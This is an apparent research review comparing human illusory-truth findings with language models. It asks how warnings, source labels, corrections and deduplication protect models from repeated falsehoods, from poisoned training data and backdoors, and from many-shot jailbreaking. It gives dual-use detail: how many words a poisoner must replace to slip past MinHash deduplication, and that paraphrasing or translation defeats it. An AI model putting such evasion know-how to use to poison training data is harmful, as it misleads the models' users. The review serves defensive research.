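Giving a warning takes less effort than judging every claim. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, told some participants that half of the experiment's trivia statements were false. The warning came before the first reading, before the final truth ratings, or both. The next table shows the percentage of statements that people rated on the "true" side of the scale.

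| Experiment and warning | New | Repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (220 people, 3–6 days' delay): none | 51.2 | 70.1 | 18.9 |
| First: before reading | 51.3 | 60.2 | 9.0 |
| Second (282 people, 20 minutes' delay): none | 47.9 | 78.5 | 30.6 |
| Second: before rating only | 45.9 | 80.4 | 34.5 |
| Second: before both | 52.9 | 65.1 | 12.2 |
| Third (404 people, 20 minutes' delay): before rating only | 48.9 | 75.9 | 27.0 |
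| Third: before both | 50.3 | 61.0 | 10.7 |

Warning people before they read the statements cut the effect by half or more, and the benefit lasted for days. Warning them only before they rated the statements did nothing. It made no difference whether the warning said that "half" or "some" of the statements were false.

Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from warnings across the literature. The illusory truth effect was 0.34 when a warning came before exposure and 0.44 without one. They suggest that many experiments with a warning also asked people to judge truth at first exposure, which leaves a warning little to add. Jalbert and colleagues' direct comparison is better evidence because they changed only the warning. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) reproduced its result in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*.

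Navarrete and colleagues then placed their trivia among statements that were blatantly true or blatantly false. People believed the trivia more when the surrounding statements were true, and this effect was as large for new trivia as for repeated trivia. The posts around a claim also strongly influenced models in the simulated news feeds. A test of warnings on models therefore needs new claims as well as repeated ones, to distinguish a smaller effect of repetition from a general loss of trust.

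Detailed warnings can work even when they come just before the test. Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016), in *Unveiling the truth*, explained the illusory truth effect to people and asked them to prevent it. Jalbert and colleagues report that only this kind of instruction, not a general warning, reduced the effect at that point. Nadarevic and Ziegler note in *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets* that even then people did not eliminate it. Schuster and colleagues' models responded in much the same way when the prompt told them to ignore simple repetition.

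In Jalbert and colleagues' study, warned participants became more sceptical of repeated statements but no better at telling true ones from false ones. A blanket warning therefore suits a source that is mostly wrong. Suppose people accept 70% of repeated statements, true or false, and a warning lowers this to 60% for both. If only one in ten of the statements is true, the warning raises their share of correct judgements from 34% to 42%. If nine in ten are true, it lowers that share from 66% to 58%.

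Models can overreact too. When a note said that three copies of a report had a single source, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no claims, although three copies should count for about as much as one. Shao and colleagues' puzzles stated exactly how much the reports depended on each other, and the strongest models discounted them by the right amount. Precise information about copying may be safer than a general warning, but the two tests also used different models and tasks.

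Other warnings in the context have worked well against false claims. An instruction to maintain correct answers made GPT-4o-mini much harder to persuade, and Qwen3.5-397B mostly rejected the false claims in Mayne and colleagues' study when the documents and their warnings were in its context.

The timing of a warning probably matters less for a model than for a person, because a late warning and the claim are both in the context when the model answers. It may still matter somewhat, because a warning can change only how the model processes the text after it. A late warning can therefore affect the answer, but not how the model processed earlier claims. A simple experiment would compare the model's answers when the same warning is at the beginning of the context and when it is at the end.

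The failure of warnings in training documents is the sharpest difference between models and people. Jalbert and colleagues' participants read a warning once, and it still protected them days later without being repeated. Mayne and colleagues put warnings in every training document, with almost no effect. A warned person may doubt the claim or look for errors while reading, but ordinary finetuning seems to have no equivalent. Penman's Goggles method is an attempt to supply one.

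### Knowing where a claim came from

In 1992, Begg and colleagues argued that two kinds of memory, recollection of the source and familiarity with the claim, affect belief in a repeated claim. A person who remembers that the claim came from an unreliable source can discount it. If the person has forgotten the source, the claim still feels familiar, which makes it seem truer.

Knowing a claim's source offers limited protection. Bell and colleagues put a bright red "Advertising" label on some product claims and a blue "Study" label on others. The labels made no reliable difference to later truth ratings among people who only read the claims, but people who judged the claims' truth at first exposure later found the advertising claims slightly less believable. Whether 20% or 60% of the claims came from advertising also made no difference. The "Advertising" label may have been too weak a signal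 that a claim was false, since advertisements are often accurate.

Stronger signals have larger effects. Ye and colleagues give a figure of −0.73 for cues about a source's reliability (such as learning that everything a female voice says is false), −0.57 for qualifiers such as "it is unlikely that", and −1.12 for feedback some time after exposure that a statement was false. Weighted by the number of measurements, their figures for all the kinds of cue average about −0.7. That is close to the difference they report between statements with a false cue and statements with none (−0.66), and far from the effect of repetition with a false cue (−0.18). The figures therefore seem to be changes in the effect of repetition, not the effect that remains. If so, the 0.04 for plain "false" labels would mean that the labels left the effect unchanged rather than cancelling it. There are only five measurements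 for these labels, so neither reading is secure.

Labelling some claims as false can also make the unlabelled ones seem more accurate, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Brashier and colleagues cite an experiment that found this effect with fake news stories. If a chatbot flags some of its sources as unreliable, its users could trust the remaining sources more, and perhaps the chatbot itself could rely on them more.

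A model doesn't need to remember a source that is named in its context. Its difficulty is in using the name. Schuster and colleagues' models preferred a government office to a social media user, but a second copy of the user's table usually reversed the preference. Source-aware retrieval takes part of this decision away from the model by grouping the passages a search returns and weighting each source once. For a question with two possible answers and sources that make independent errors, the right weight for a source that is correct with probability p is

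weight = log[p / (1 − p)]

A public register that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and a blog that is right 65% of the time gets 0.62. Four independent blogs with the same answer have a combined weight of 2.48 and should outweigh the register. Four copies of one blog post should still have a weight of 0.62, but a program that counts passages gives them 2.48 and wrongly chooses the blog's answer over the register's.

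Getting the formula's inputs is harder than applying it. The Pravda network has about 150 sites, which a program would count as separate sources if it identified sources by web address. The program instead has to group pages by where their text originated, using evidence such as shared wording, links and publication dates. It also needs an estimate of each source's reliability, which is hard to get for a new site and easy to fake if it depends on how many other sites agree.

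The counterpart in training is metadata conditioning, which gives the model information about a document, such as its web address, along with the text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's address before its text for most of pretraining, then left the addresses out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way matched the performance of standard pretraining with a third less data, and adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt made harmful output less likely. The model had evidently learned to connect an address with a kind of writing. These results don't show whether it would also learn to distrust claims from an unreliable site.

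The evidence on that question is mixed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their model learned slightly more from statements with a reliable marker. Slocum and colleagues tried a special prefix, and Mayne and colleagues attributed statements to an unreliable source, but neither method did much to prevent belief.

The prefix and the attributions were tested only in finetuning. Metadata such as a site's address might work better in pretraining, where the same address would appear on thousands of pages whose claims other sites contradict. The model would then predict text better if it attributed those claims to the site. A proper test would be to plant the same falsehoods in two large training sets, one with addresses and one without, and ask the resulting models about them in prompts that mention no site.

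### Corrections and competing text

A correction has to repeat the false claim, but there is little evidence that this strengthens belief in it. Psychologists worried for some years that it could, calling this the familiarity backfire effect, and guides for journalists advised against repeating a myth while debunking it. Ecker and colleagues trace the only clear demonstration to an unpublished experiment in which people read a leaflet that set myths about the flu vaccine beside facts, and half an hour later misremembered many of the myths as facts. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the backfire effect*, report that later studies failed to find the effect even under conditions that should have favoured it.

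If corrections backfire, they would be most likely to do so with people who have never heard the false claim before. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, with three experiments and 1,156 people. In one story, a football team leaves out its star player, and some readers learn only that the reason was not a failed drug test. Such corrections did not make people rely more on the false explanation, either immediately or a week later. But the evidence was mixed in the third experiment, which used stories chosen to make readers distrust the correction.

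But corrections often work only in part. People who first read that the player had failed a drug test may keep using that explanation after it is corrected. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One account is that people want a complete explanation of an event, so they keep using the false cause if the correction doesn't offer another. On this account, a good correction would supply the true cause.

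Mayne and colleagues found that a correction works on a model in training if the denial is in the same sentence as the claim. The arrangement of a correction has much less effect on people. For example, putting the truth both before and after the falsehood, as is often advised, seems to work no better than other orders.

Models may also benefit from an alternative answer, for a different reason. Sentences denying that Brennan Holloway was a dentist still linked his name with "dentist", whereas sentences giving him another job would have made a different word more probable in the same place. This idea fits the drop in belief that Mayne and colleagues found when they added the true account of events to their documents.

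In Churina and colleagues' experiment, the share of false answers among clear ones roughly followed the share of false texts. If that held elsewhere, a developer facing F false documents would need F × (1 − q) / q true ones to reduce the false share to q. Reducing it to 10% would take 2,250 true documents against 250 false ones, or 90,000 against 10,000. A developer could manage this for one claim they know about, but not for every falsehood on the web.

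A single correction can help more in web search, where the main problem seems to be that some subjects have no competing page. A fact-check that ranks well gives the chatbot another source. Newsrooms therefore shouldn't withhold a correction for fear of spreading the claim to people or chatbots. They should, however, put the denial in the same sentence as the claim and state what really happened.

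### Removing the copies

Although people can't unsee a repeated slogan, developers can deduplicate a training set or a list of search results, which means deleting repeated text before a model processes it.

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short code, called a hash, from each document. Documents with the same text get the same hash, so the program can keep one document per hash. Other programs find long stretches of identical text in documents that otherwise differ. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used web collection. Models they trained on data with the repeated text removed reproduced memorised passages about a tenth as often.

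A new headline or a changed date is enough to give a copy a different hash. To catch such near-duplicates, programs usually break each document into overlapping sequences of a few words and measure how many sequences two documents share:

similarity = number of sequences in both documents / number of sequences in either

This is the Jaccard similarity, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long with billions of pages, so a method called MinHash reduces each document to a list of numbers, chosen so that two documents agree on any one number with a probability equal to their similarity, s. The program splits the list into b groups of r numbers and compares two documents only if they agree on a whole group. The chance of that is

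P(compared) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

If someone replaces words at regular intervals in a 300-word article divided into five-word sequences, each replacement destroys up to five sequences. The table is based on an assumed 20 groups of 5 numbers.

| Words replaced | Similarity | Chance that the program compares the two texts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 98% |
| 20 | 0.49 | 45% |
| 30 | 0.33 | 7% |
| 60 | 0 | 0% |

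Changing one word in ten is nearly always enough to keep the program from comparing two copies, and changing one in five leaves no sequence intact. If the program does compare them, it may still keep both because their similarity falls below the developer's threshold for deletion. A language model can rewrite an article far more thoroughly at almost no cost. Translation, which the Pravda network uses in bulk, has the same effect.

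Comparing whole documents can also miss a passage copied into an otherwise different page. That may be why Waight and colleagues found so much wording from Chinese state media in CulturaX even though its creators had removed near-duplicates.

Slocum and colleagues' experiments show that models also learn from paraphrases, not only from exact copies. Deduplication therefore stops exact copying, the easiest form of repetition, but leaves paraphrasing, which is more effective.

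A program could instead compare documents by meaning, using a model that converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. This can catch paraphrases and translations. But two journalists who separately investigate the same event will also write texts with similar meanings, just as a journalist and a plagiarist will. Deleting all but one of the independent reports would remove the confirmation that makes repetition good evidence. A claim and its denial can also get similar lists because they share almost all their subject matter, so a poorly designed program might keep the claim and delete the correction.

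Deduplication can reduce a model's false answers when the false documents are mostly copies, but it can increase them when the true documents are. True facts are often repeated for good reasons. Suppose a training set has 1,000 true documents on a question, all copies of 10 original texts, and 250 false documents paraphrased carefully enough not to count as near-duplicates. A model that reproduced these frequencies would answer falsely 20% of the time. Removing near-duplicates leaves 10 true documents and all 250 false ones, which raises the rate to 96%. If the training set instead has 900 copies of one false article and 100 separately written true ones, deduplication lowers the rate from 90% to 1%.

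A developer can reduce this problem by recording what the program removes. If a public register, a newspaper and an anonymous user publish the same sentence, the program can put one copy in the model's context with all three names attached. This suits models like those in Schuster and colleagues' experiment, which responded mainly to the number of copies. But if the sources agreed independently, those models would give the additional names too little weight. The program should therefore merge passages only when it has evidence that one comes from another, and the prompt should state that evidence.

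### Which remedies carry over

The next table compares the remedies for people and, in three settings, for models. "Open" means the evidence doesn't settle whether the remedy works.

| Remedy | People | Claims in context | Poisoned training data | Many-shot jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy first | Removes or shrinks the effect | Open | Possible as a filter, limited by what the judge knows | No close counterpart |
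| Warn | Halves the effect if given before reading | Works, but models can overreact | Fails in finetuning | Worked in one early test |
| Identify the source | Helps if people remember and use it | Helps, but copies can outweigh it | Fails in finetuning, open in pretraining | Helps alongside finetuning |
| Correct | Works in part, with little risk of backfire | Helps, especially if no other page competes | Works within the sentence | A refusal after the question helps |
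| Remove copies | Impossible | Works on copies that the program can identify | Stops exact copies, not paraphrases | Little to remove |

Claims in the context are the easiest case, because the model can still read the warning, the source and the correction when it answers. In the most promising defence, the retrieval system would trace which passages copy each other, merge the copies, keep the names of their sources and show the model how the remaining reports depend on one another. Results on the puzzles by Shao and colleagues suggest that the best current models would then weigh the reports well. Tracing copies is difficult on the open web, where propagandists have good reason to hide them. Small models that answer without reasoning would need more help, perhaps including the distillation that Schuster and colleagues used against repetition bias.

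Developers should judge a remedy for training data by which sentences it makes the model more likely to write, rather than by what a careful reader would conclude from the document. Putting a denial in the same sentence as a false claim, adding a true document on the same subject and deleting a false document all change what the model learns to write. Filtering comes first because a model can't learn from a deleted document, but it depends on recognising the falsehood. Metadata conditioning deserves a large test because it might help with falsehoods that nobody has recognised. Backdoors need separate defences because a model can answer every ordinary question correctly and still respond to the trigger.

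Remedies drawn from research on people fit many-shot jailbreaking least well, since its examples need not contain any false claim. Checking each example for accuracy would miss an accurate answer to a request the model should have refused. It would be more useful to check whether the developer's rules allow the answer. Deduplication fails too, because the examples can all differ, and sets that cover many topics carry over best to new requests.

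Two of the remedies have counterparts that work on language models. Warnings before and after the prompt nearly stopped one attack. Ackerman and Panickssery's sanitization acts as a kind of source label, because it keeps a user's text from passing as earlier turns of the assistant. Neither defence changes how strongly a model follows a long pattern. Finetuning on long attacks weakened that tendency in a small model, but no experiment on human belief would have suggested this defence.
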